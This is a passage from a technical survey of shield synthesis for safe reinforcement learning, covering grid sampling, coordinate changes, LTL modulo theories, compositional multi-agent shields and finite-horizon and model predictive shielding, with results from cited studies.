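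One way around this is to over-approximate. For each cell and action, a program such as JuliaReach computes a region guaranteed to contain every outcome, and the game includes a move to every cell that the region touches. Some of these moves may be impossible in reality, which makes the shield stricter but not unsafe.

The other way is to sample. The program places $n$ evenly spaced points along each axis of a cell, simulates the action from every point, and adds a move to each cell where a simulation ends. Sampling can miss moves, which can make the shield unsafe. For example, if the program sampled only the middle of each ten-litre slice of the tank, no simulated level would leave its slice within a second, and the shield would let the agent keep the valve closed forever.

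For the bouncing ball, the two methods compare as follows:

| Cell width | Method | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2 samples per axis | 1 min 50 s | shield with an unsafe run |
| 0.02 | 4 samples per axis | 2 min 14 s | shield, no violation in tests |
| 0.01 | 4 samples per axis | 19 min | shield, no violation in tests |
| 0.01 | JuliaReach, time step 0.002 | 24 h 30 min | no safe action at the start |
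| 0.01 | JuliaReach, time step 0.001 | 41 h 5 min | shield, safe by construction |

In the tests, an agent that chose its actions at random played a million episodes under each sampled shield. A million episodes without a violation show, with 99% confidence, that fewer than about 5 in a million episodes contain one. This is strong evidence only for an agent that acts at random. An agent that learns to maximize reward might reach a gap in the shield more often if the gap lies on a high-reward path.

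For a voltage converter that must keep its output within half a volt of 15 volts, the program produced a shield that passed the tests when it used the coarsest grid and two samples per axis. With three samples per axis, it found more moves and classified the starting state as losing. The first shield apparently existed only because the program had missed some moves.

Random effects make it easier to miss moves. In the 2023 experiments, the researchers sampled the random quantities systematically, as an extra axis, or used the worst value where they knew it. Uppaal Coshy's simulator instead draws outcomes at random. This works automatically for a much wider range of models, but it can miss rare outcomes unless the user sets the tool to repeat each simulation many times.

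The grid also covers only a limited range of speeds, which a falling ball may exceed. By default, Uppaal Coshy reports an error if a simulation leaves the grid. The user can instead declare everything outside the grid to be safe or unsafe. Declaring it unsafe makes the shield forbid hitting a ball that is already moving fast, while declaring it safe makes the guarantee depend on those states actually being safe.

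### Coordinates that fit the motion

Some systems need a fine grid only because they move at an angle to its lines. The 2024 paper by Brorholt and colleagues gives the example of a point that circles the centre of a plane, with a round obstacle at the centre. The point's distance from the centre doesn't change, so if it starts outside the obstacle, it never touches it.

On a grid of 16 square cells, the obstacle touches the four middle cells, so these count as unsafe. The other cells contain points at different distances from the centre, and some of these points move into an unsafe cell at the next step. Their own cells then count as unsafe too, and after a few rounds the program has marked every cell unsafe.

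In polar coordinates, which give each point's angle and its distance from the centre, a circle around the centre is a straight line along the angle axis. A point moving along that circle therefore stays in the same ring of cells. The cells that touch the obstacle are still unsafe, but the unsafe set never grows.

To find the moves from a cell in the new coordinates, the program converts the cell back to the original coordinates, applies the action there and converts the results to the new coordinates. The researchers prove that a shield computed this way is also safe in the original coordinates. The proof holds even if several original states share the same new coordinates, because the program then has to apply the action to all of them. But the proof assumes that the program finds every move, and the case studies use sampling, which can miss some.

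| System | Original coordinates | New coordinates | Cells before | Cells after | Time before | Time after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite avoiding obstacles | horizontal and vertical position | angle and distance from the centre | 176,400 | 27,300 | 2 min 41 s | 10 s |
| Bouncing ball | velocity and height | velocity and energy | 520,000 | 650 | 19 min | 1.3 s |
| Cart-pole | angle and angular velocity | angle and shifted angular velocity | 900 | 400 | 0.51 s | 0.24 s |

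The ball gains the most because its mechanical energy stays constant in free flight. For a ball with a mass of 1 kilogram at height $p$ and velocity $v$, the energy is

$$E = 9.81\,p + \tfrac{1}{2}v^2.$$

In the original coordinates, at a speed of 10 metres per second, states in a cell that spans 0.1 metres and 0.1 metres per second can differ in energy by about 2 joules. The environment can choose the worst of these states after every step, so in the game the ball can lose up to 2 joules every 0.1 seconds in mid-air. This false loss is harmless only if the cells are very small. With energy as an axis, a ball in free flight stays in the same row of cells, and only a hit or a bounce moves it to another.

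When the researchers combined energy with height instead of velocity, the program marked every cell unsafe. Energy and height determine the ball's speed but not whether it is rising or falling.

The 19-minute figure probably overstates the speed-up. In the 2023 experiments, a grid of 3.6 million cells took 19 minutes, and one of 900,000 cells took a little over two. For 520,000 cells, the speed-up from the new coordinates is probably closer to 100 times than to 900. The researchers chose the grid sizes by eye so that the plots of the two shields looked alike, and neither shield is strictly more permissive than the other.

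For the satellite, the new shield is clearly better and takes less computation. The old one ruled out a large area around the central obstacle where flying ahead is safe. Agents trained in the original coordinates earned a return of 1.50 under the new shield and 0.79 under the old one.

The first two case studies depended on someone knowing the right physics. For the cart-pole, the researchers knew of no conserved quantity that would help. They ran the safety game for only three rounds on a coarse grid, fitted a cubic curve to the middle of the region that was still safe, and measured angular velocity from that curve. This cut the number of cells by a little more than half. Changing coordinates also doesn't reduce the number of axes, so a system with ten relevant quantities still has $g^{10}$ cells, though $g$ is smaller.

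A finished shield usually takes much less memory than its grid, because it often allows the same actions in neighbouring cells. As a decision tree, the ball's shield needs 940 nodes in the original coordinates and 49 in the new ones. Uppaal Coshy includes an algorithm that merges cells into such trees. Merging helps if the shield has to run on a small device, but Uppaal Coshy must first solve the game on the full grid.

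### Keeping the numbers in the specification

A rule such as "the chosen speed must not exceed the measured limit" compares two numbers, regardless of how many values each can take. LTL modulo theories allows such comparisons in a formula, where ordinary LTL allows only true-or-false propositions. The "theory" defines the type of data and its operations, such as whole numbers with addition and comparison.

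Rodríguez and Sánchez (2023), in *Boolean Abstractions for Realizability Modulo Theories (Extended version)*, translate these formulas into ordinary LTL. In one of their examples, the environment picks a whole number $x$ at each step and the controller answers with a whole number $y$. There are two constraints:

$$G\big((x<2) \rightarrow X(y>1)\big) \;\land\; G\big((x\ge 2) \rightarrow (y\le x)\big)$$

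The formula contains three different comparisons: $x<2$, $y>1$ and $y\le x$. (The comparison $x\ge2$ is just the negation of the first.) The translation replaces each one with a Boolean output. By itself this gives the controller too much freedom, because it could declare all three true at once, and no numbers make them so. The translation therefore adds a requirement that lists which combinations the controller can really produce for each $x$:

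| Environment's number | Combinations open to the controller |
|---|---|
| $x = 1$ | $y>1$ and $y>x$; or $y\le1$ and $y\le x$ |
| $x \le 0$ | the same two; or $y\le1$ and $y>x$ |
| $x \ge 2$ | $y>1$ and $y\le x$; or $y>1$ and $y>x$; or $y\le1$ and $y\le x$ |

In the Boolean game, the environment picks a row and the controller picks a combination from it. An ordinary synthesis tool can solve this game. The controller wins, for example by always answering 2.

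The list depends on whether the variables are whole numbers or real numbers. If the second constraint required $y<x$ instead of $y\le x$, the environment could play 0 and then 2. The controller would need a whole number greater than 1 and less than 2, so the specification would be unrealizable. With real numbers, the controller could always answer 1.5.

This method needs no grid and no upper limit on the numbers, but the amount of computation now depends mainly on the number of comparisons. With $n$ comparisons there are $2^n$ combinations and $2^{2^n}$ sets of combinations, any of which might be a row of the table. Three comparisons give 256 candidate rows, of which only three occur here, and five comparisons give 4.3 billion. The simplest version of the method checks every candidate with a solver that handles arithmetic. A version that is faster in practice uses each answer to rule out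 many other candidates, but its worst case is still doubly exponential.

Each check determines whether there is an $x$ for which the controller can produce certain combinations and no $y$ produces any other. Realizability is decidable if the theory has an algorithm for questions of the form "is there an $x$ such that for all $y$...". Such an algorithm exists for addition and comparison of whole numbers and for real arithmetic with multiplication, but not for whole-number arithmetic with multiplication.

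A second limit, which matters more for shields, is that each comparison can only use numbers from a single step. A formula therefore can't express that the next water level equals the present level plus the inflow. If it could, a specification could simulate a machine with two counters, and no algorithm can decide for every such machine whether it halts. The method therefore suits rules about the current sensor reading and the chosen action. For the tank, where danger builds up over several seconds, the engineer still needs a model with a finite number of levels.

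Rodríguez, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories*, build two kinds of shield from the Boolean game. One follows a single winning controller and accepts the agent's number if it makes the same comparisons true as the controller's number. If the controller outputs 2 when $x=10$, the agent may choose anything from 2 to 10, but the shield replaces 0 even when 0 would break no rule. The other uses the whole winning region and accepts every safe combination of true and false comparisons, but it takes longer to compute.

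A translation that takes less computation can also make the shield stricter. To decide realizability, a program can leave out the row for $x\le0$, since $x=1$ leaves the controller fewer options and so is at least as good a move for the environment. A shield built from the shorter table treats $x=0$ like $x=1$. If $x=0$ and the agent answers $y=1$, both $y\le1$ and $y>x$ are true, but the shield replaces the answer because that combination is missing from its table. The reduction is sound and decides realizability correctly, but the shield is no longer maximally permissive.

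### Using the shield only where the policy needs it

These shields must evaluate comparisons and sometimes call a solver while the agent is running. Producing an output took 0.16 milliseconds on average in tests with 13 specifications, which adds up when a shield enforces many rules. In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) encoded 1,000 formulas for a simulated agent that must avoid obstacles on its way to a target. With the shield checking every step, episodes took 31 to 40 times as long as without it, although the shield changed only 5% to 11% of the actions.

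Their remedy is to find out in advance where the trained policy needs no supervision:

1. A sampling program divides the possible inputs into regions and estimates in which of them the policy always acts safely.
2. A verification tool for neural networks, Marabou, tries to prove each estimate. If it finds a counterexample, the region counts as unsafe.
3. A clustering program merges the unsafe regions, of which there were about 60,000, so that the agent can quickly check whether its current input lies in one. Merging may include some safe inputs, which only means that the shield runs more often than necessary.
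4. The shield runs only when the input lies in one of these merged regions.

For five policies, the shield was then active in 29–45% of steps, and episodes took 13–22 times as long as without a shield. In a second task, where a robot navigates without a map, the slowdown fell from 4.4–4.8 times to 1.5–3.6 times. The researchers skipped Marabou's proofs in that task to save time, so the results there carry only a probabilistic guarantee.

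For each of the five policies in the first task, verification found inputs on which the policy acts unsafely, even though it had completed 100 random trials without a collision.

None of this reduces the time synthesis takes. Computing the shield took less than three seconds, while verifying one policy took 1.4 to 2.3 hours on a cluster with 160 processors. The method also works best for rules that concern only the current input and action. In the tank example, closing the valve at 3 litres causes a violation three seconds later. Marabou would therefore have to check, for every state of the specification automaton, that the policy's action stays in the winning region, which would require solving the safety game first. The proofs also apply to only one fixed policy, so an agent that is still learning needs the shield at every step.

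## Splitting one shield into several

If a system has $k$ parts that never affect each other, and each part needs a game of $N$ states, an engineer can solve $k$ games of size $N$ instead of one game of size $N^k$. For six parts with 1,000 states each, that is 6,000 states in total instead of $10^{18}$. Each part gets its own local shield. If the safety rule is a list of separate rules for the parts, the local shields together allow exactly the actions that one maximally permissive shield would allow.

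In most systems the parts do affect each other. A local shield then has to assume something about the rest of the system, for example that the car behind will brake in time. Assume-guarantee reasoning is a method for checking that such assumptions fit together. Each shield guarantees a property of its own part and may rely on what the other shields guarantee. The local shields protect the whole system under these conditions:

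- The local guarantees together imply the global rule.
- Every assumption that a local shield makes is something that another part guarantees.
- The guarantees don't depend on each other in a circle.

Circular assumptions between shields are dangerous. Suppose two robots stand on either side of a doorway with room for one. Each shield guarantees that its robot stays out as long as the other does. If both enter at the same step, neither shield has broken its guarantee, because both assumptions were false.

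Shields can safely rely on each other's guarantees in a circle if a broken guarantee can affect the other shields only at a later step. One shield would have to break its guarantee first, but all its assumptions would have held until then, so it should have kept the guarantee. This argument doesn't apply to the doorway example, where both guarantees concern the same step.

### Two tanks and one pump

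Suppose two tanks share a pump that can fill only one at a time. Each tank loses between 0 and 1 litre per second, and the pump delivers between 1 and 2. Neither tank may run dry.

Each tank has a local shield. With the pump on, a tank gains at least as much as it loses, so its level can't fall. The shield can let the agent leave the pump off while the tank holds more than 1 litre, and require the pump to be on at 1 litre or less.

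Together, however, the tanks can lose 2 litres per second, while the pump is sure to supply only 1. In the worst case, the total falls by 1 litre per second whichever tank the agent fills. If each tank starts with 50 litres, at least one is dry within 100 seconds. So no joint strategy exists, even though both local shields do. Each local shield works only if its tank can have the pump whenever it needs it, and nothing guarantees this. Choosing different local guarantees would not help, because any set of local shields that enforced the rule would itself be a joint strategy.

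If the pump always delivers 2 litres per second, a timetable solves the problem. Tank A may use the pump in even seconds and tank B in odd ones. Each tank then loses at most 2 litres every two seconds and can gain at least 2. Each shield guarantees that it uses the pump only in its own seconds, which it can do without relying on the other shield.

The timetable makes the shields stricter. Suppose tank A holds 1 litre, tank B holds 80, and it is B's turn. A single shield for both tanks would give the pump to A, but under the timetable A has to wait and may run dry. To prevent this, A's local shield must require pumping in the seconds assigned to A whenever the tank holds 2 litres or less, instead of 1 litre or less.

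A timetable also works for the four tanks whose valves may switch only one at a time. Each tank can switch its valve only every fourth second, so its local game has about 2,400 states, compared with 131 billion for the joint game. All four tanks can use the same shield with shifted clocks. Between turns, a tank can lose 4 litres if its valve is closed and gain 8 if it is open, so on a tank's turn the agent may choose "closed" if the tank holds 5 litres or more and "open" if it holds less than 91.

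With more tanks, each one waits longer for its turn. With 33 tanks, "closed" is safe only at 34 litres or more and "open" only below 33. A tank at 33.5 litres has no safe setting, and the environment can bring a tank to that level from any other level. The timetable therefore works for at most 32 tanks. A joint shield could give turns to the tanks that need them most, but its game would have more than $10^{91}$ states.

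### Shields for blocks of a map

*Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2021) compares a central shield for all agents with factored shields. The central shield checks the agents' joint action and, if it is unsafe, changes the actions of as few agents as possible. A factored shield monitors one block of the map and whichever agents are in it. To cross a border, an agent requests to leave one shield and join the next. If either shield rejects the request, the agent stays where it is.

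In their example, two robots share a corridor of six cells, with one shield for cells 1 to 3 and another for cells 4 to 6. The blue robot is in cell 3 and the orange one is in cell 4. If orange tries to enter cell 3 while blue stays there, the shield for cells 1 to 3 blocks it, and orange has to stay in cell 4 even though its own shield would have allowed the move. Because this can happen, the shield for cells 4 to 6 must keep a third robot out of cell 4 until orange has left. If cell 3 were free, a central shield could let orange and the third robot move in the same step.

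The experiments used four grid maps with two agents each and two navigation tasks with four agents each. Synthesis took less than two minutes for every shield, on a computer with 16 GB of memory. On the grid maps, central synthesis failed with more than two agents. The factored shields watched blocks of 3 by 3 cells on the maps and 5 by 5 in the navigation tasks. This table gives the average reward on the maps after training, with the average number of steps in brackets:

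| Map | Central shield | Factored shields | No shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISR | 93.9 (7.0) | 93.7 (7.3) | 89.5 (8.7) |
| Pentagon | 88.4 (12.1) | 84.9 (13.2) | 89.0 (11.0) |
| MIT | 73.9 (28.4) | 38.0 (30.0) | 30.4 (42.9) |
| SUNY | 88.4 (12.0) | 83.8 (14.0) | 84.8 (14.0) |

Agents with either kind of shield never collided with each other. Factored shields added a few steps on every map, and on the MIT map they also halved the reward. The penalty is one point for a step and ten for hitting a wall, so the extra steps can't explain that drop, but wall collisions may account for much of it. In the navigation tasks, agents without shields collided 207 times in one task and 14,419 times in the other over 20,000 training episodes, while agents with factored shields never did. In the second task, the shielded agents earned less reward.

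*Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes agents getting stuck at borders because shields reject valid moves, and proposes shields that merge when agents come close. Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024), in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, object that the merged shields check only a fixed number of steps ahead, so they can't guarantee safety indefinitely. They also point out that factored shields save much computation only if few agents ever interact.

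### Guarantees in a fixed order

Brorholt and colleagues instead give each agent its own shield, which uses only what that agent observes and needs no communication at run time. They avoid circular reasoning by numbering the agents. The shield of agent $i$ may rely only on the guarantees of agents with lower numbers:

1. Choose a guarantee $\varphi_i$ for each agent so that all the guarantees together imply the global rule.
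2. For agent $i$, remove from the model all behaviour that $\varphi_1, \dots, \varphi_{i-1}$ rule out.
3. Reduce the model to the variables that agent $i$ observes. A local state counts as unsafe if it fits any global state that violates $\varphi_i$.
4. Solve the local safety game.

One of their case studies is a platoon of cars driving in a row. The front car behaves unpredictably. Every second, each car behind it brakes, coasts or accelerates to keep the distance to the car ahead above 0 and below 200 metres. It observes this distance, its own speed and the speed of the car ahead.

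A car in the middle can't guarantee this by itself. If the car behind hits it, both are stuck, and the middle car can no longer avoid a crash with the car ahead. Observing the car behind wouldn't help, since the middle car can't make it brake. The order therefore starts with the last car, which has nobody behind it. Its shield guarantees that it never hits the next car. The next car's shield relies on this guarantee and gives the same one to the car ahead, and so on to the front.

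With three cars and a maximum distance of 50 metres, a central shield took 78 minutes to synthesize and the local shields took 3 seconds. At the full 200 metres, the researchers stopped the central computation after 12 hours, when it was less than 3% complete, while the local shield took 6.5 seconds. Since all followers face the same local game, this one shield could work for all nine followers in a platoon of ten cars.

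If speeds change in steps of 2 metres per second and distances in whole metres, each follower's game has about 51,000 states. The joint game for ten cars has about $5 \times 10^{32}$, too many for any program to list. On the same assumption, the three-car game that took 78 minutes has only about 10 million states, so a faster program could probably reduce that time considerably.

The other case study is a chemical plant with ten storage units that pass liquid to each other and to two consumers. Each agent observes a clock and the volume in its own unit, and opens or closes three inflows. No unit may overflow, and units 9 and 10, which supply the consumers, may not run empty. Acting alone, unit 9's agent can't guarantee that the unit won't run empty, because the consumer can draw up to 6.3 litres per second through two pipes, while the unit's only outside supplier may deliver as little as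 2.15.

This resembles the two tanks and the pump, except that other units can make up the difference. With all three inflows open, unit 9 receives at least 6.45 litres per second. The researchers therefore added a guarantee that no unit ever runs empty. Units 1 to 3 can meet this guarantee without relying on other units, units 4 and 5 rely on units 1 to 3, and so on down to units 9 and 10. The local games differ only in whether a unit has one or two outflows, so there are two to solve, and solving both took less than a second. The joint game would have more than a billion joint actions at each step and about $10^{17}$ combinations of volumes if volumes were divided into one-litre slices.

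Brorholt and colleagues chose all these guarantees by hand, and they call finding them "an art". Their rule also needs an order, so it doesn't cover cars on a circular track, where no car is last. The argument about the first broken guarantee does cover circular tracks, if a crash affects the car ahead only from the next step on.

### Dividing a finished shield

*Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2022) divides a central shield among the agents so that they no longer have to communicate. Each agent needs its own list of actions, and every combination of choices from these lists must be safe. Each agent must also be able to work out the shield's next state from what it observes, without knowing what the others did.

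Their algorithm handles each state of the central shield separately. In the doorway example, the central shield allows every joint action except both robots entering at once:

1. Start with one safe joint action, say "both wait". Each robot's list now contains "wait".
2. Try adding "enter" to robot 1's list. The only new combination is "robot 1 enters, robot 2 waits", which is safe, so the action stays.
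3. Try adding "enter" to robot 2's list. This would also allow both robots to enter, so the algorithm rejects it.

Robot 1 now has the right of way in this state, and the safe joint action in which robot 2 enters is lost. Trying the robots in the other order would give robot 2 the right of way.

On the same four maps that ElSayed-Aly and colleagues used, dividing the shield ruled out few additional joint actions. Out of 25 joint actions for two agents, the central shield allowed 23.30 on average and the divided one 22.07. The agents' returns were mostly similar, though on the Pentagon map with fixed starting positions they fell from 89.0 with the central shield to 82.0 (standard error 5.8) with the divided one. In a task where two particles have momentum that the agents can't observe, agents with divided shields did better than agents with the central one (82.8 against 70.9).

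This method removes the need for communication but does not reduce the computation needed for synthesis, because it has to solve the joint game first. Central synthesis took about five minutes, and dividing the shield took less than 30 seconds. Before cleanup, the shield for the maps had 71,130 states and the one for the particles had 170,348. *Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2024) later addressed the case where agents observe different things.

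The largest of the four maps has 230 cells, so three agents have at most about 12 million combinations of positions. That is not many for a safety game, so the earlier failure to synthesize central shields for three agents was probably due to the tool or how the researchers encoded the game. Still, each additional agent can multiply the number of combinations by 230.

### Guarantees that depend on each other

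Some teams need agents to rely on each other within the same step. Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, allow this by checking all the agents' guarantees together. They call a list of guarantees, one per agent, a contract.

To check a contract, the program first tests whether the guarantees together imply the global rule. It then builds a game whose states combine the full state of the environment with an automaton for each guarantee. It removes every state where a guarantee has already failed. Then it repeatedly removes states where it can't give each agent a non-empty list of actions such that all combinations avoid the removed states, until it finds no more. If the initial state remains, the contract is valid. The program never assumes one guarantee to prove another, so circular dependence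 between guarantees doesn't invalidate the result.

In the doorway, the contract "robot 2 always stays out" lets robot 1 enter, and another favours robot 2. During training, a selection program tries the valid contracts and uses those that bring the team more reward more and more often, switching only between episodes. A strict contract can bring more reward than a permissive one if it allows the right joint action.

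In one of the six benchmarks, two agents hold doors open by standing on plates while a third, the runner, goes through to a goal. The rule is that the runner must always have a way back until it reaches the goal. If the runner's shield has to allow for the others stepping off their plates at any moment, it must keep the runner away from the doors, which is safe but prevents it from finishing the task. If a contract commits both holders to staying on their plates until the runner reaches the goal, the runner may go through. In this benchmark and two others, no ordinary set of local shields could enforce the chosen rule. For example, an agent can't keep its reserved route clear if its teammate hasn't promised to stay off it.

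This approach preserves more useful behaviour than fixed priorities, but it loses the saving in computation. Each game contains the full environment state, and the program must solve a new game for every contract that passes the first test. It searched 12,001 contracts for a platoon of three cars and found 22 valid ones, and it found 390 among 4,097 for a foraging task. The benchmarks were small, with the cars' speeds, for instance, ranging only from 0 to 2.

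### Splitting the rule and recombining the games

An engineer can also split the rule and combine the games for its parts, as the synthesis tool Cosy does for finite-trace specifications. If the rule is "A and B", a state that is losing for A alone is losing for the whole rule, so the program can merge all of A's losing states into one before it combines A's game with B's. *A Compositional Framework for On-the-Fly LTLf Synthesis* uses this merging to shrink the games. The same step works for a shield and doesn't make it stricter, because the program still solves the combined game at the end. For example, it would find that the two tanks with the weak pump have no joint strategy.

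The saving depends on how many states the program can discard early. In the single water tank, only nine of the 588 permitted states are losing, so discarding them early would shrink the joint game for four tanks with a shared valve rule by about 14%.

*Scaling GR(1) Synthesis via a Compositional Framework for LTL Discrete Event Control* (2025) reports that a related method did better than solving everything at once on some families of problems and worse on others. The paper suggests that the method helps when it can merge equivalent states in a partial combination, or when controlling one part makes many states unreachable. In one family where it did worse, the program combined several height monitors early. Their combination was almost as large as the full product of their states, so the program had built nearly all of those states before it reached the parts that might have reduced their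 number.

### Where splitting stops helping

Rules about totals are especially hard to divide. Melcer and colleagues give the example of requiring an even number of agents to choose a certain action. With ten agents, 512 of the 1,024 joint choices are safe. If any agent's list includes both options, that agent can make an even total odd by switching, so independent lists can preserve only one of the 512 safe joint choices.

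A limit such as "at most three of ten machines may run" is less extreme. Independent lists can preserve eight of the 176 safe combinations by letting three fixed machines switch on and off freely and keeping the other seven off. A timetable can rotate which machines may run, as with the valves, but a machine that needs to run outside its turn must still wait.

Dense interaction between agents also removes the saving. A car in a platoon needs to observe only one neighbour, but a robot on an open floor may meet any of the other robots. A shield for a 3 by 3 block has to track whether each agent is outside the block or in one of its nine cells. This gives about $10^m$ combinations for up to $m$ agents, or 100 for two agents and a billion for nine. The engineer can cap $m$ and refuse entry when the block is full, but then agents queue at the border.

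Local shields can also be so cautious that the agents achieve nothing. Yang and Yoshida (2026), in *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, measured this with robots that can't communicate and observe only nearby cells. They derived local shields from a global one. Like other shields for hidden state, each local shield allows only actions that are safe in every situation its robot could be in. The cautious version tracks no more than that the robots must stay in safe states, while the permissive one also distinguishes what the robots currently observe. On a 4 by 4 grid with nine obstacles, robots that chose at random among the allowed actions had these results:

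| Robots | Viewing distance | Shield | All robots reached their targets | Shield had no safe action to offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 cells | cautious | 5.1% | 0% |
| 2 | 2 cells | permissive | 92.9% | 0% |
| 2 | own cell only | permissive | 29.5% | 32.5% |
| 3 | 2 cells | permissive | 53.3% | 2.2% |
| 3 | 1 cell | cautious | 0.6% | 0% |
| 3 | 1 cell | permissive | 25.6% | 41.4% |

No shielded robots collided, whereas two robots without shields collided in 72.7% of runs and reached their targets in the rest. The cautious shield mostly kept the robots where they were, so two robots reached their targets less often than they did without a shield. The permissive shield worked well for two robots that could see at least one cell ahead, but it often ran out of safe actions when two robots could see only their own cells or when three robots could see only one cell ahead. For a real robot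 in that position, even standing still is unsafe if another robot may be moving into its cell.

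## Finite lookahead and computation at run time

A shield computed in advance determines which actions are safe in every state the agent could reach, over an unlimited future. An engineer can relax either requirement. A finite-horizon shield only ensures that the agent can avoid a violation for the next $h$ steps. A run-time shield does its computation while the agent is operating, and only for states the agent is about to reach. Many systems do both. A finite horizon can weaken the safety guarantee, and run-time computation can make the agent wait.

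### What each relaxation saves

On a full model, a finite horizon means stopping the loop for the safety game after a fixed number of rounds. Each round checks every action in every state, so the work grows in proportion to the number of states, the number of actions and the horizon. This saves little for an ordinary safety game, because an algorithm that follows each transition only once already solves the game in linear time without a horizon. The horizon helps more when the program computes probabilities, because each round can change them at many states, and without a horizon the program has to repeat the rounds until they settle.

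Starting at the current state and exploring only what the agent can reach within $h$ steps saves more computation. If each state has $b$ possible successors, there are up to $b^h$ paths. In the game for four water tanks, each state has 625 transitions, so a three-step search has about 244 million paths and a six-step search has about $6 \times 10^{16}$.

Many of these paths lead to the same states, so a program that records which states it has visited does far less computation. In three steps, a tank's level can fall by up to three slices or rise by up to six, which gives ten possible slices and, with six valve states, at most 60 states per tank. Four tanks then have at most 13 million reachable joint states, compared with 131 billion in the full game. For six steps, the limit is 169 million. By 33 steps, the range covers the whole tank, so limiting the lookahead no longer reduces the number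 of states. The program also has to search again as the agent moves.

### Braking too late

Suppose a car is moving towards a wall at its top speed of 5 cells per step, and each step of braking lowers its speed by 1. If it brakes immediately, it covers 4, 3, 2, 1 and then 0 cells, so it needs five steps and 10 cells to stop. If it coasts for one step first, it needs 15 cells.

A shield with a three-step lookahead lets the car coast if some continuation avoids the wall for three steps. Coasting once and braking twice covers 5 + 4 + 3 = 12 cells, so the shield allows coasting with 12 free cells ahead. After coasting, the car has 7 cells left but needs 10 to stop. At the next step the shield detects the coming crash, but no action can prevent it any more.

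| Lookahead | Free cells at which the shield lets the car coast |
|---|---|
| 1 step | 5 or more |
| 2 steps | 9 or more |
| 3 steps | 12 or more |
| 4 steps | 14 or more |
| 5 steps or longer | 15 or more |

With a long enough horizon, the shield gives the same guarantee as the full safety game. Five steps are enough for this car. Three are enough for the single water tank, because the loop finds all nine losing states in two rounds and the shield needs one more step for the action it is checking. In general, if the loop adds its last state in round $r$, a lookahead of $r + 1$ steps forbids exactly the same actions as the full shield. Finding $r$ usually means solving the whole game, unless the engineer can derive a limit on $r$ from physics, as with a braking distance.

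### A fallback policy that restores the guarantee

A short search can also give an unlimited guarantee if the engineer already has a policy that keeps the system safe from certain states. Osbert Bastani used this idea for model predictive shielding in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (2019). Before each step, the shield does the following:

1. Predict the state that the agent's action would lead to.
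2. Simulate the backup policy from that state. The state is recoverable if the backup policy safely reaches a condition that it can maintain forever, such as standing still.
3. If the state is recoverable, execute the agent's action. Otherwise, execute the backup policy's action.

If the system starts in a recoverable state, it stays in recoverable states, because either the shield has just checked the next state or the backup policy is following a route that the shield checked earlier. *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (2019) gives the example of a robot that can brake safely to a stop, and concludes that the method ensures safety over an infinite horizon. This guarantee holds with certainty as long as the predictions are right.

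For the car, a five-step simulation of braking allows coasting with 15 free cells or more, just as the full shield does. A three-step simulation is too short for a car at speed 5 to stop, so it would restrict the car to 3 cells per step however far away the wall is. The short horizon now makes the car slower instead of unsafe. Lengthening the horizon also takes little extra compute if the model is deterministic, because the shield simulates one policy along one path instead of exploring $b^h$ paths.

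The method depends on a good backup policy. A robot that brakes to a stop isn't safe if another robot may drive into it, and an aircraft can't stop in mid-air. A backup policy that only brakes also makes the shield intervene where a driver could have swerved, so the shield is generally not maximally permissive.

If the agent has to learn how its environment behaves, the guarantee becomes probabilistic. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) uses a statistical model that predicts a range of likely next states. A state counts as recoverable if the backup policy succeeds from it with high probability. Checking this at every training step takes up most of the training time.

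### Probabilistic shields with a ten-step horizon

The Pac-Man shield by Jansen and colleagues has a finite horizon and no backup policy, but the researchers still computed it in advance. If $\text{risk}(a)$ is the lowest achievable probability of being caught within ten steps after action $a$, the shield allows $a$ if

$$\delta \times \text{risk}(a) \le \text{risk of the safest action},$$

where $\delta$ is a number between 0 and 1. With $\delta = 0.5$, an action may be up to twice as risky as the safest one. With $\delta = 1$, the shield allows only the safest actions, and with $\delta = 0$ it blocks nothing. The safest action always passes, so the agent never runs out of actions, even when all of them are dangerous. If the safest action carries no risk within the horizon, any $\delta$ above zero blocks every action that carries some.

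There were two reasons for the finite horizon besides computing time. Over an unlimited future, the probability of a violation is often one whatever the agent does, so it can't be used to compare actions. Errors in the estimated behaviour of the ghosts also accumulate with each predicted step.

A finite horizon also lets the program leave out any ghost that can't reach Pac-Man within ten steps, because that ghost can't affect the risks. The program analyzes the remaining ghosts one at a time and combines the results as if the collisions were independent events, which can underestimate the danger. If Pac-Man is in a corridor with a ghost on either side, he could escape either ghost alone by running the other way, so each analysis may give a low risk even though he can't escape both.

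The shield reduced how often Pac-Man was caught during 300 training episodes, but it didn't bring the number to zero:

| Maze | Ghosts | Score without shield | Score with shield | Games won without shield | Games won with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 by 7 | 1 | −360 | 535 | 4% | 84% |
| 17 by 6 | 2 | −196 | 254 | 4% | 40% |
| 17 by 10 | 3 | −221 | −41 | 1% | 7% |
| 27 by 25 | 4 | −129 | 340 | 0% | 0% |

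Jansen and colleagues explain that with three or four ghosts, a ten-step horizon can't keep Pac-Man from being surrounded before he finishes the game. Analysing the ghosts separately may have made this worse.

In a second experiment, a forklift collected packages in a warehouse shared with other forklifts. Shielding only the crossings nearest the crowded exit saved computation. The forklift succeeded in 16% of its runs with no crossings shielded, 31% with two, and 71% with eight. Shielding more than eight made little further difference.

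### Small risks that add up

The threshold rule compares the actions available at one moment and does not limit the risk of a whole run. Suppose a robot faces an unavoidable 1% risk of crashing at the end of its route. Before that, it passes 100 places where it can take either a safe detour or a shortcut with a 1% risk of crashing. Even with an unlimited horizon, a shield with $\delta = 0.5$ allows every shortcut, because each one raises the risk to just under twice the lowest achievable level. A robot that takes them all has a 64% chance of crashing.

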